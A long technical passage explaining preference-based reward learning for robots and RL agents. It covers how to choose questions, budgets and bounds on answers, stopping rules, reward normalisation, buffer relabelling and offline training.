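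These gains required a lot of computing. A run took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods, mostly because the program kept retraining the candidate policies. An owner might have to spread 20 answers over several days. Updating the candidates only once reduced the time to 10 to 20 hours but lost much of the benefit.

The version for neural networks had less consistent results. It learned from 1,400 scripted comparisons on each of eight simulated robot tasks. On average, its policies improved faster than those trained on questions chosen by information gain or at random. It was clearly better on the one-legged Hopper, about equal on Walker, and worse than random selection on HalfCheetah.

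### What the reward has to get right

Ignoring tilt makes sense only while the robot stays at the same desk. If it moves to a desk where the direct route passes under a low shelf, so the cup has to tilt, question D becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed to find a good policy in one environment may not be the best for learning a reward that works in others.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* lets the designer decide which similarities between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two rewards agree in the relevant way. The robot then asks the question after which two rewards drawn from the updated belief should agree most:

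score(Q) = sum over answers q of E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P̄(q)

E is the average over pairs of weight vectors drawn from the current belief, and P̄(q) is the overall chance of answer q. The formula gives more weight to pairs in which both vectors make the answer likely, so the robot does not need a new sample for every possible answer. It can also calculate f once for each pair and reuse the results for all candidate questions.

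Suppose f is 1 when two rewards have the same best route and 0 otherwise. The average agreement is 0.5 before any question is asked. The next table compares this score with the other criteria. It includes question A, which shows two nearly identical carries, and question C, for which only R1 implies a different answer from the other rewards.

| | Information about the weights (bits) | Expected value (points) | Information about the difference between routes (bits) | Agreement on the best route |
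|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question B | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.905 |
| Question C | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.627 |
| Question D | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For a robot that will move to other desks, f could measure whether two rewards predict the same answers about movements there, or whether they rank those movements similarly. Another option is EPIC distance, which ignores certain differences between reward functions that never change the best policy. With a suitable choice of f, the formula becomes ordinary information gain.

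The paper tested the criterion in three settings where the reward had to transfer:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, but the reward was for another.
- A program learned a view of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, then applied it to comments on a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for readability, sentiment and relevance.

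In all three, the new criterion produced rewards that agreed with the true reward in the new setting better than those produced by information gain. A program answered the questions, giving the wrong answer about 5% of the time. The experiments did not include random questions, so they don't show how much the criterion improves on the simplest alternative. They also measured agreement between rewards, not the behaviour of a robot trained on them.

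### Asking about what the agent does now

A much simpler way to make questions relevant is to restrict the pool of clips they draw on. PEBBLE keeps its agent's past experience and can reuse it for training and for questions. As the agent improves, much of that experience comes from policies it no longer follows. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that questions about such experience waste answers. They instead pick clips at random from the agent's most recent trajectories.

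The first test took place on a flat, open area where an agent had to travel from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), moving up to one unit in each direction per step. A program compared five-step clips, preferring those that stayed closer to the goal, and gave only eight answers in total. The first question was random in every version. After that, one version kept choosing clips at random, one chose them by ensemble disagreement, and one used recent clips.

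The random and disagreement versions mostly asked about places the current policy did not visit. The version with recent clips learned much faster. Its learned reward could differ from the true one, but it discouraged detours more strongly, which guided the agent more clearly toward the goal.

Hu and colleagues then tested their full method on nine harder tasks, again with scripted answers. In most tasks, they drew questions from the last ten trajectories, whereas PEBBLE's usual pool holds 100. PEBBLE chose its questions by disagreement. The table gives average final scores for four of the tasks, with the door task scored by success rate.

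| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | Hu and colleagues' method | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot walking, 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Some of this improvement came from two other changes in the full method, which trained the agent more heavily on recent experience and cut each pair of clips into shorter pairs to get more training examples. But restricting the questions alone improved PEBBLE considerably on all three tasks where Hu and colleagues tested this change separately. Results also varied widely between runs. For the four-legged robot, the standard deviation was about 300 points with either method, so that lead is uncertain.

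The method also did better than PEBBLE on the Cheetah task with 100 human answers. Two people gave the answers and could skip pairs that were hard to judge. Skipped pairs did not count towards the 100.

Choosing questions by disagreement impaired some of Christiano and colleagues' agents, and poor uncertainty estimates are a more likely explanation than old experience. Their reinforcement learning algorithm trained on fresh experience, so their clips already came from policies close to the current one.

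### Behaviour the agent has not tried

Restricting questions to recent clips could leave the robot stuck with a mediocre habit. Suppose it has settled on the direct route and passes 9 to 12 cm from the laptop. Comparing these passes can teach it to prefer 12 cm, but the owner never gets to say that a pass at 30 cm would be much better.

Hu and colleagues tested whether broader questions would help by taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of past experience and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the simulated walking and running tasks fell. They argue that old experience contains highly rewarded behaviour only by chance, so most questions about it are wasted.

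This result is good evidence against asking about old behaviour, but it gives little evidence about untried behaviour. The store contains only what the agent has already done, much of it when the agent was less skilled. A question about the wide route would be different, because the robot may never have taken that route and it could be the best one.

Hu and colleagues' mathematical argument has the same limit. They show that if the learned reward is wrong by ε on average where the current policy goes, the estimated value of that policy is wrong by at most

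ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount applied to reward one step later and α is the error in fitting the value estimate. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can therefore add up to 1. The bound shows why accuracy matters along the current path. It does not limit the error for a different path, which the robot also has to evaluate if it is to find something better.

The agent can add new behaviour to the pool by exploring. Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning algorithm rewards some randomness in the agent's actions, so new movements keep appearing among the recent clips. When they removed this reward, performance got worse. But random variation around the direct route may take a long time to produce a complete wide route.

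The pool can also be too narrow, because clips from very few trajectories tend to resemble each other and comparing them provides less information. Reducing the pool from ten trajectories to five did not always help, and enlarging it to 50 did not help in the four-legged running task. Ten was generally a good compromise in these simulations, though the right number presumably depends on how quickly the policy changes.

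Lindner and colleagues' method for neural networks generates untried behaviour more deliberately. It trains three extra policies, each for a different plausible reward, and draws questions from their clips as well as the current policy's. In the coffee example, one of these policies might take the wide route because the robot hasn't ruled out that the owner cares a lot about the laptop. Removing the extra policies' clips made learning worse on most tasks but better on the swimming task. Training the extra policies increased computing time about fourfold, from roughly 20 hours to 80.

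## How many questions to ask and when to stop

### A rough count in bits

A robot can estimate how many answers it needs before it asks anything. Suppose the reward has five weighted features. Only the direction of the weight vector affects which behaviour is better, and four numbers describe it. Placing each in the correct tenth of its range takes

4 × log₂ 10 = 13.3 bits

The robot needs at least 14 perfect answers if each comparison provides one bit. An owner who is right 95% of the time can provide at most 0.71 bits per comparison, and at that rate the robot needs about 19 answers.

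The count treats all weights as equally important, but often they are not. The table task in the study by Tung and colleagues had four weights, and learning their direction would take 10 bits by this method, yet six answers gave a median accuracy of 0.97. The penalties for passing over electronics and for a long path were at least ten times as large as the other two, so a robot that learned those two could rank most behaviours correctly. The delivery task had five weights of more varied size, and six answers gave a median accuracy of only 0.78. In simulation, that task took about 16 questions to learn, which is close to the rough count.

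The count also assumes that late answers are as informative as early ones, but answers become less informative as the belief narrows, because the rewards that are still plausible make similar predictions. If two equally likely rewards predict leads of +3 and −3 for the first behaviour, an answer provides 0.72 bits. With leads of +1 and −1 it provides 0.16 bits, and with +0.3 and −0.3 only 0.016. When the leads are small, halving them roughly quadruples the number of answers the robot needs. The robot can compensate by showing behaviours that differ more, within the limits of the desk and the arm.

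### What researchers have proved

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that about m log(√m/ε) questions are enough to find m weights to within an error ε, if every answer is correct. The method is a binary search in which each question roughly halves the remaining range of one number, until the weights lie inside a small box. For five weights and an error of 0.1, four halvings in each of four directions are enough, for a total of 16 questions. The method requires the robot to be able to produce a pair of behaviours with almost any difference in features.

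Mistakes change the picture. The method for noisy answers repeats each question and follows the majority, and the number of repeats grows with

1 / (p − ½)²

where p is the chance of a correct answer when the weights are only just far enough from the dividing line to matter. In their set-up, no behaviour can lead another by more than 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with five weights and an error of 0.1, p is 0.5125 and the formula gives 6,400 repeats per question, before constants. For an owner whose answers are ten times as sensitive to the reward (β = 10), it gives 67. A robot that updates a belief does not need to repeat questions like this, because every answer to a different question also counts as evidence.

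Ge and colleagues also showed that a robot may never find the weights if it cannot choose which pairs to ask about. Suppose one route in every pair is faster, steadier and farther from the laptop. An owner who makes no mistakes always picks that route, whatever the weights. Mistakes help here if they follow a known formula, because the robot can work out from their frequency how much more the owner values the better route.

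The number of questions needed depends as much on what the robot has to learn as on how noisy the answers are. According to *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), ranking n objects described by d numbers takes at least about 2d log₂ n comparisons, because there are roughly n^(2d) possible rankings. For 1,000 trajectories and five features, that is about 100 comparisons. A complete ranking has to settle many near-ties that the robot could ignore if it only had to find a good trajectory.

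Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the number of questions depend on how close the options are. Their program keeps a confidence interval for the lead in each pair. Once an interval excludes zero, it shows which option the person prefers, and the program stops working on that pair. For each remaining pair, the simpler of their two algorithms measures how far the interval extends past zero on its shorter side. It then asks about the pair with the largest such distance. Suppose there are five pairs, each testing one feature, with leads of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, so that d = 5 and ε = 0.1. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs d/ε² answers, or 500, while theirs needs d + 1/ε², or 105.

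They also proved that no method that works reliably for every reward can improve much on the main term of their other algorithm's bound, as long as the leads are not too large. But the constants are large. With five such pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for that algorithm's warm-up phase gives more than 380,000 answers. At the end, the program repeats all the questions from its main rounds, because its confidence formula holds only for questions chosen without looking at the answers. Even the better algorithm uses most of its questions to settle the pair with a lead of 0.1, where the owner would lose least from a mistake.

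Other guarantees concern the resulting policy. The method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) needs about κd³/ε² comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best. The number κ measures how flat the answer curve becomes. It is 4 when the options are equal, 22 if leads can reach 3 points, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. At a 10-point lead, almost everybody gives the same answer, so the answer provides little information about the size of the lead. An earlier bound for a similar method grew with κ². *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) gives a bound of about d²/Δ² questions, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best. This bound does not depend on how long the program runs, because the program asks a question only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

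| Guarantee | Answers needed, without constants | Five features, target of 0.1 | Meaning of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, perfect answers | m log(√m/ε) | 16 | Error in the weights |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* | d²/Δ² | 2,500 | Gap between the best option and the next |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | κd³/ε² | At least 50,000 | Shortfall of the policy |

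These figures show how the number of questions needed grows. They are not suitable as question budgets for a robot, because they cover the worst case and apply to different targets.

If the questions are simple enough, the number needed does not have to depend on how accurate the policy must be. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the person calls single actions good or bad, and the true reward is 1 or 0. Kong and Yang assume that the person's chance of saying "good" is never close to 50%. If the person is right at least 80% of the time, that chance is always at least 30 percentage points away from 50%, so an estimate accurate to within 30 points is enough to give exactly the right reward. The number of questions then grows with the length of the task and the square of the reward's complexity. The assumption fails for a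 person who finds many actions neither good nor bad.

Learning a reward without a feature list can take far more answers. Pavlovic and colleagues assume only that the reward and the physics vary smoothly, and the smoother they are, the faster the guarantee improves with more answers. If the smoothness parameter is half the number of dimensions, the upper bound on the average shortfall shrinks with the twelfth root of the number of answers, so halving it would take 4,096 (2¹²) times as many. For extremely smooth functions, that factor approaches four.

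### What experiments have used

Actual budgets are much smaller than the guarantees require. The next table gives no times for the feature-based studies because they set their budgets as a number of questions.

| Study and task | Form of the reward | Answers | Human time | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues: table, delivery | 4 or 5 weighted features | 6 per task and method | – | 25 recruited users |
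| Merker and colleagues: coffee and similar tasks | Weighted features | 10 per task | – | 12 recruited users |
| Bıyık and colleagues: driving, tossing, reaching | Weighted features | 15 per task and method | – | 15 and 12 recruited users |
| Lee and colleagues: pole swing, backflip | Neural network | 50 each | At most 1 hour | Authors |
| Lee and colleagues: waving a leg, natural walking | Neural network | 200 each | At most 1 hour | Authors |
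| Lee and colleagues: walking and running | Neural network | 400 to 1,400 | None | Scripted teacher |
| Christiano and colleagues: simulated robots | Neural network | 700 | 35 to 58 minutes, at 3 to 5 seconds each | Contractors, authors for two tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues: backflip, running on one leg | Neural network | 900 and 800 | Under 1 hour each | Authors |
| Christiano and colleagues: Atari games | Neural network | 5,500 | About 5 hours | Contractors |

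The clearest sign of progress with neural rewards is the drop in the number of answers used to teach a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used 900 in 2017, and Lee and colleagues used 50 in 2021. Both teams answered the questions themselves and judged the result from videos. They knew what kind of answer the program could use, so an ordinary owner would probably need to give more.

Tests with a scripted teacher show more reliably how much a given number of answers achieves. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, training on 700 error-free answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Training on 1,400 worked slightly better, possibly because the learned reward was also given for actions that usually lead to success. With 1,400 answers, Lee and colleagues' agent matched one trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. But these figures do not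 carry over directly to people. Christiano and colleagues ran each human test once but averaged three or five runs with the scripted teacher.

### Why the number of questions can mislead

Comparing two whole trajectories takes longer than comparing two short clips, so the number of questions is a poor measure of the owner's time. Suppose an owner watches two 20-second carries one after the other and takes 5 seconds to choose. Fifteen such questions take about 11 minutes, while 700 clip comparisons at 4 seconds each take 47 minutes. The clip method uses 47 times as many questions but only about four times as much of the owner's time.

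The owner also needs time to prepare. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging any clips, because a short clip means little to someone who doesn't know the game. For 50 questions at 4 seconds each, that preparation would take longer than the answers. If the robot needs half a minute to choose each question, the owner will also spend over seven minutes waiting for 15 questions.

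A fair comparison would give every method the same number of minutes of the person's time, from the first instruction to the last answer. If the answers come from paid contractors, methods can also be compared by cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing, and concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That reasoning doesn't apply to a household robot, whose owner might let it compute overnight but refuse to answer questions for five hours.

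### Spreading the questions over training

Some questions have to wait until later in training, because the agent cannot yet show the person every situation it will reach. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

They therefore asked many questions early and fewer later. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed the movements of an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the rate of new questions was proportional to

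2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it fell to half after 2 million frames and to a tenth after 18 million. On Atari, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came before training, and the rate then fell more slowly, with 5 million in place of 2 million. Over a run of 50 million frames, that formula puts half of the remaining 5,000 answers in about the first 12 million. The early answers give the agent a usable reward to start with, and the later ones correct it as the agent reaches new states. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not swamp new ones. An owner who has given only 50 answers can hardly afford to have any thrown away.

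People do not keep to such schedules on their own. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule for the one-legged Hopper robot, the agent's progress became irregular. An owner who answers a week's questions in one evening would cause the same problem, because all the answers would be about one stage of training.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' schedule suits an owner better. Their program collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them, and starts a question session only when those pairs would raise a measure of total information by a set factor. If the factor is two and there is one feature, each session needs about twice as many trajectories as the last, so the number of sessions grows only with the logarithm of the training time. Within a session, the program picks the most informative pairs, and the owner can answer the questions in any order. On a simulated pole-balancing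 task with synthetic answers, the version with sessions and chosen pairs performed best and used far fewer questions than the version that asked in every round.

The first session is also more useful if the agent has varied behaviour to show the person. Lee and colleagues have their agent explore for 10,000 steps before it asks any questions, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. On the four-legged robot, this helped the agent learn faster and improved the final result.

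### Fatigue

Little is known about how many questions a person can answer before the answers get worse. Tung and colleagues limited their study to three methods to avoid tiring the participants, but they did not base this limit on a measurement of fatigue. Average answer times of 3 to 5 seconds show that contractors could keep going for hours, but not whether their last hundred answers were as careful as their first.

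A robot could check whether its owner is tiring by repeating some early questions at the end. Suppose the owner answers correctly 95% of the time at the start. If accuracy stays the same, the two answers to a repeated question agree 90% of the time. If it has fallen to 75%, they agree 72% of the time. Five repeats are a weak test, because a tired owner would still match all five earlier answers in one session out of five, and a fresh owner would contradict at least one in two sessions out of five. A study with many participants could measure the decline more reliably and suggest a default session length.

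### When the next question costs more than it is worth

The cost that Bıyık and colleagues assign to each question also lets the robot decide when to stop. They measure the cost of question Q, written c(Q), in bits. The robot asks the question with the highest value of

information gain(Q) − c(Q)

and stops when this value is negative for every question. The argument for stopping then has three steps:

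1. Take any list of k further questions. Its total information is the gain from the first answer, plus the gain from the second once the robot knows the first, and so on.

2. On average, earlier answers can only reduce what a later question adds. Each question on the list therefore adds no more than it would if the robot asked it now.

3. The total gain minus the total cost is then at most k times the best value available now. If that value is negative, so is the total.

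In the other direction, if some question has a positive value, asking it improves the expected total, so the robot should not stop yet.

The proof covers lists of questions that the robot fixes in advance. If the robot can instead choose its next question or stop after each answer, the rule can make it stop too early. Suppose four rewards are equally likely, and each of four questions separates one reward from the other three, with answers that are 95% reliable. Any of these questions, asked first, provides 0.56 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.57 bits, the rule has the robot stop before asking anything. But if the robot asks about R1, there is a 72.5% chance that the answer is no. Only three likely rewards then remain, and a question about R2 would provide 0.64 bits. Asking about R1, and then about R2 only after a "no", has an expected net gain of about 0.05 bits. The loss from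 stopping is small here, so the rule is still a reasonable approximation, but it is not optimal in general.

The tests also favoured the rule. Bıyık and colleagues gave a question a smaller penalty when the two behaviours differed mainly in one feature, reasoning that people find such questions easier to interpret. They tuned a constant in the penalty on 100 simulated users so that the questions would end roughly when the learned weights stopped improving. On 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest in all four tasks. Results were similar when every question had the same penalty. The study with real people used a fixed number of questions, so it did not test the rule.

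### Bits are not better behaviour

The score in those tests was information minus cost, and an owner cares about neither. Question D in the earlier example provided 0.71 bits about how much the owner minds a tilted cup, but the cup tilts equally on both available routes, so the answer can't help the robot choose between them. With a cost of 0.2 bits per question, the robot would still ask it under this rule.

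The rule can also skip a question that matters. Suppose a shortcut has a 98% chance of being 1 point better than the usual route and a 2% chance of being 30 points worse, because the owner may keep something fragile there. Even a perfect answer would provide only 0.14 bits, so the rule skips the question. If the robot doesn't ask, it takes the shortcut, and its expected gain is 0.38 points. If it asks, it takes the shortcut only when it is safe, and its expected gain is 0.98 points. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 points on every trip, compared with nothing for question D.

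A better rule would value answers and behaviour in the same units. Question B, which asked the owner to choose between the wide and the direct route, was worth 1.35 points per carry. If a point is worth one second of the owner's time and the question takes 20 seconds, the benefit exceeds the time spent after 15 carries. A robot should therefore ask if it serves coffee every morning, but not if it is on loan for a day. To make this calculation, the robot needs to know how much a point is worth to the owner, which it can't work out from the weights alone.

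### Asking first or asking during use

All these rules assume that the questions end before the robot starts work. Kong and Yang separate the stages completely. The robot explores without a reward, then asks its questions, then plans from what it has recorded. It can use the same exploration for several tasks, each with its own questions, but it has to ask about situations that may never arise.

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued instead for a single policy that decides both what to do and when to ask. To do this, they treat the person as part of the robot's environment and the true reward as a hidden fact about that environment. Such a robot can begin with the steps that are right under every plausible reward and postpone a question until the answer matters. For example, it could fill the cup before it knows which route the owner prefers,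 and ask about tilt only if it meets a low shelf.

The number of answers saved by waiting to ask depends on how likely each question is to matter. Suppose there are 20 possible questions, each with a 10% chance of mattering. Asking them all beforehand takes 20 answers, while asking only when one matters takes two on average. But interrupting the owner at work is more of a burden than asking a question in a planned session. If it is three times the burden, waiting is better for any question with less than a one-in-three chance of mattering, and asking beforehand is better for the rest.

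Leaving questions until later has drawbacks. The robot has to plan for every answer it might get at every later moment, which is far harder than optimising a fixed reward. The owner may be out when the robot reaches the shelf, so the robot also needs a safe way to wait. And a reward that keeps changing is harder to test before the robot starts work.

The two approaches also overlap. Christiano and colleagues note that their method is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward. In their version, the person can only state preferences. Their agent asks questions while it learns, but it does not decide when a question is worth interrupting the person.

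How the robot should explore depends on whether its mistakes matter while it is learning. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues have one version of their algorithm for each case. The first is for a robot already at work, such as one carrying coffee past a laptop. It samples a reward close to its current estimate and follows the best policy for that reward, so its behaviour improves as the answers come in. The second is for practice, and samples rewards without regard to what the owner seems to like. The robot may behave badly throughout, so this version should be run in a simulator, but the final policy has a guarantee. They leave open whether one algorithm could both improve the robot's behaviour as it learns and guarantee the final policy.

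## Running reinforcement learning on the learned reward

A reward function only scores behaviour. The robot still has to find behaviour that scores well, either by searching through trajectories or by reinforcement learning.

### When a search through trajectories is enough

The cup-carrying arm usually doesn't need reinforcement learning. Merker and colleagues' bank held 50,000 trajectories with measured features, so a computer could score them all almost instantly and pick the best. Without a bank, a planner can compute a new trajectory if it can accurately predict where each action will move the arm.

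However, a trajectory is a fixed list of actions, so if someone moves the laptop halfway through the carry, the robot has to stop and plan again. Planning also gets harder as tasks get longer and outcomes become more random. It fails when the predictions are poor, which often happens when a leg strikes the ground or fingers grip something soft.

Reinforcement learning handles these cases by trial and error. Training takes far longer than planning one trajectory, but the trained policy immediately gives an action for any state. Research on rewards with a few features therefore mostly uses planning, while research on neural rewards mostly uses reinforcement learning.

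### The training loop

With a neural reward, the robot usually repeats five steps:

1. Fit the reward network to all the answers so far.
2. Normalise its output.
3. Train the policy on the normalised reward for a while.
4. Ask the person about clips of the new behaviour.
5. Refit the reward network and return to step 2.

Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward networks, trained the agent and asked the person questions at the same time, with each process passing its latest results to the next. To limit overfitting, they held back about 37% of the answers from each reward network and adjusted a penalty on large parameters until the error on those answers was 1.1 to 1.5 times the error on the answers used for fitting. On Atari, they trained the reward networks for 200 passes before the agent started learning, because an agent that learned from untrained networks might pick up habits it could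 not unlearn.

Normalisation is necessary because the size of the rewards is partly arbitrary. Suppose one network gives three steps rewards of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and another gives them 30, 34 and 38. In a task of fixed length, both networks imply the same best policy, but a learning algorithm may treat them differently. For example, many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to keep the agent exploring, and a bonus that matters when rewards differ by 0.4 has almost no effect when they differ by 4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, turning both lists into −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

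Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation of the learned reward to 1 for the simulated robots. For Atari they chose 0.05, which let them keep the learning settings they used with the games' own rewards. They normalised each network's outputs before averaging across the ensemble so that a network with large outputs would not dominate. Training on the learned reward still tended to be less stable than training on the true one.

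### A constant that the answers cannot reveal

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, but it can change which policy is best if episodes can end early. The table shows the total reward for two policies under two reward functions that differ by 0.2 at every step.

| Reward per step | Policy lasting 50 steps | Policy lasting 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
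| +0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | −5 | −1 |

An agent that receives +0.1 per step does best by keeping the episode going, while one that receives −0.1 does best by ending it as soon as possible. With the −0.1 reward, a walking robot learns to fall over if falling ends the episode.

Normalising the reward to a mean of zero doesn't solve this, because it sets the constant from the agent's average reward over recent steps, which has nothing to do with whether the person wants the episode to end.

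Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the ranking of policies if all trajectories from any given state have the same length, as in tasks that run for a fixed time or never end. For example, in a never-ending task with a discount of 0.99, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step adds 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 to the value of every policy.

Christiano and colleagues made all their tasks meet this condition. Their robots' episodes had originally ended when a robot fell over or otherwise left a permitted range. They replaced this ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the person's answers. In the Atari games, they reset the game after a loss without telling the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. They gave a different reason for these changes, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls reveals something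 about the task that the agent should have learned from the person.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proposes another remedy, which keeps the early endings. After an episode ends, the program adds imaginary steps in which nothing happens and the reward is fixed at zero. A 50-step clip might then contain ten real steps and 40 imaginary ones. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every real step raises that clip's total by 2 and the total of a clip with 50 real steps by 10. This difference changes the predicted answer, so the program can now infer the constant from the person's answers. The remedy only helps if some clips include an ending.

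### When the reward changes during training

Every time the reward network learns from new answers, the agent's goal changes a little. How much this matters depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from fresh attempts by the current policy and then discards them, so it always trains on up-to-date rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, although these need a great deal of practice.

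An *off-policy* algorithm keeps its past experience in a *replay buffer* and trains on it many times. Each stored entry contains a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The algorithm uses these entries to learn a Q-function, the estimate of future reward introduced earlier, by moving its value for each state and action towards

stored reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

where γ is the discount. The stored reward may have come from a reward network that has since changed. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 steps in which the cup passes close to the laptop. The robot took 900 of them when the network still gave such steps +0.5, and 100 after new answers had lowered this to −0.5. The average stored reward is +0.4, so the agent goes on learning that close passes are good.

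Lee and colleagues solved this in PEBBLE by relabelling the whole buffer after every reward update. All 1,000 steps in the example would then have a reward of −0.5. Relabelling requires no new questions and no new practice, because the computer only has to run the stored steps through the reward network again. The Q-function still needs some training to catch up with the new labels. PEBBLE works as follows:

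1. The agent first explores without asking any questions, as described earlier. The formula for its reward during this stage is

   exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state in the buffer)

2. The agent holds a question session about every 20,000 steps. With a budget of 1,400 answers, the two-legged Walker asked 140 questions per session, each comparing two clips of 50 steps.

3. Three reward networks learn from all the answers so far. Each network's output stays between −1 and 1.

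4. The program relabels every step in the buffer with the new reward.

5. The agent trains on random samples from the buffer with *soft actor-critic*, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards randomness in the agent's actions. It adds new steps to the buffer as it practises, then returns to step 2.

At this rate, Walker's questions took ten sessions and ran out after roughly 200,000 steps. The exploration in step 1 gives the teacher more varied clips to compare, and it also fills the buffer with steps that become ordinary training data once they are labelled with the learned reward.

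Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm. A scripted teacher answered the questions. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. In the same tasks, Preference PPO received up to 2,100 answers and still did worse than PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks with a simulated robot arm, but these took between 2,500 and 50,000 answers.

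To find out which parts of the method mattered, Lee and colleagues tested it on the four-legged robot with some parts removed. Relabelling improved performance considerably on its own, and the initial exploration added to the gain. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on two of the three locomotion tasks. Comparing longer clips worked better than comparing single steps. They also tested different ways of choosing questions and got the mixed results described earlier.

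*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) still uses relabelling, but with a different off-policy algorithm and with preferences supplied by a language model. Its system collects its first experience under an arbitrary stand-in reward instead of exploring for novelty.

### Training from recorded data only

When trial and error would be too slow or dangerous, the robot can learn from recordings of earlier movements instead. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning. *PrefMoE* (2026) labels such recordings with a learned reward, as in the ten-answer experiments described earlier, and trains a policy on them with *implicit Q-learning*.

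Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the value of actions that nobody has tried. It learns how much better than usual each recorded action turned out for its state (its advantage) and trains the policy to copy the better actions more often. Zhou and Biyik's experiments weighted each recorded action by exp(3 × advantage), capped at 100, so an action with an advantage of 0.5 counted about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the policy would copy the better action almost exclusively, which is another reason to normalise the rewards.

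Yang and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from ten answers using OPRIDE, which adds two features to this procedure. Each task had 1,000 recorded trajectories. A programmed controller with added noise produced 50, and a version of it that acted at random 80% of the time produced the other 950.

The first feature is the way it chooses questions. The program trains two reward models and a value function for each, V₁ and V₂, which estimate the total future reward. It then picks the pair of recorded clips A and B with the largest

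|[V₁(A) − V₂(A)] − [V₁(B) − V₂(B)]|

Suppose V₁ gives the wide route 10 and the direct route 6, while V₂ gives them 7 and 9. V₁ − V₂ is 3 for the wide route and −3 for the direct route, so the score is |3 − (−3)| = 6, which reflects that the two value functions rank the routes in opposite orders. If V₁ were 3 points higher than V₂ for every clip, the score would be zero. The program repeats the training after every answer, so an owner would have to wait between questions.

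The second feature is meant to make the agent cautious. The program lowers the discount from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each training batch where the value estimates disagree most. If the next state has an estimated value of 50, an uncertain step that leads there gets credit for 35 instead of 49.5. This discourages uncertain steps only when values are positive. If the next state had an estimated value of −50, the lower discount would make the uncertain step look better, at −35 instead of −49.5. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 in their theory, which rules out negative values, but comparisons alone don't determine whether rewards are positive.

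The table averages the published scores for seven tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Lower discount when uncertain | How the program chose questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No | At random | 46 |
| Yes | At random | 58 |
| Yes | By disagreement about the reward | 57 |
| Yes | By difference in value | 83 |

Both features helped, and choosing questions by value helped more. However, two of the seven tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for almost two-thirds of the improvement from choosing questions this way. Yang and colleagues also report that lowering the discount works better than penalising uncertain rewards directly. That comparison is unreliable, because the scores for penalised rewards are identical to those of a baseline that chose its questions at random. The lower discount may therefore have scored higher because it was used with better questions.

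Yang and colleagues report that OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on a main set of ten robot-arm tasks, although the ten scores they list average 67.3. Lindner and colleagues' method, information-directed reward learning, came second with 57.0, and choosing questions by disagreement scored 30.4. More answers helped on some tasks. In a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with 10 answers to 76 with 20, but only to 80 with 100.

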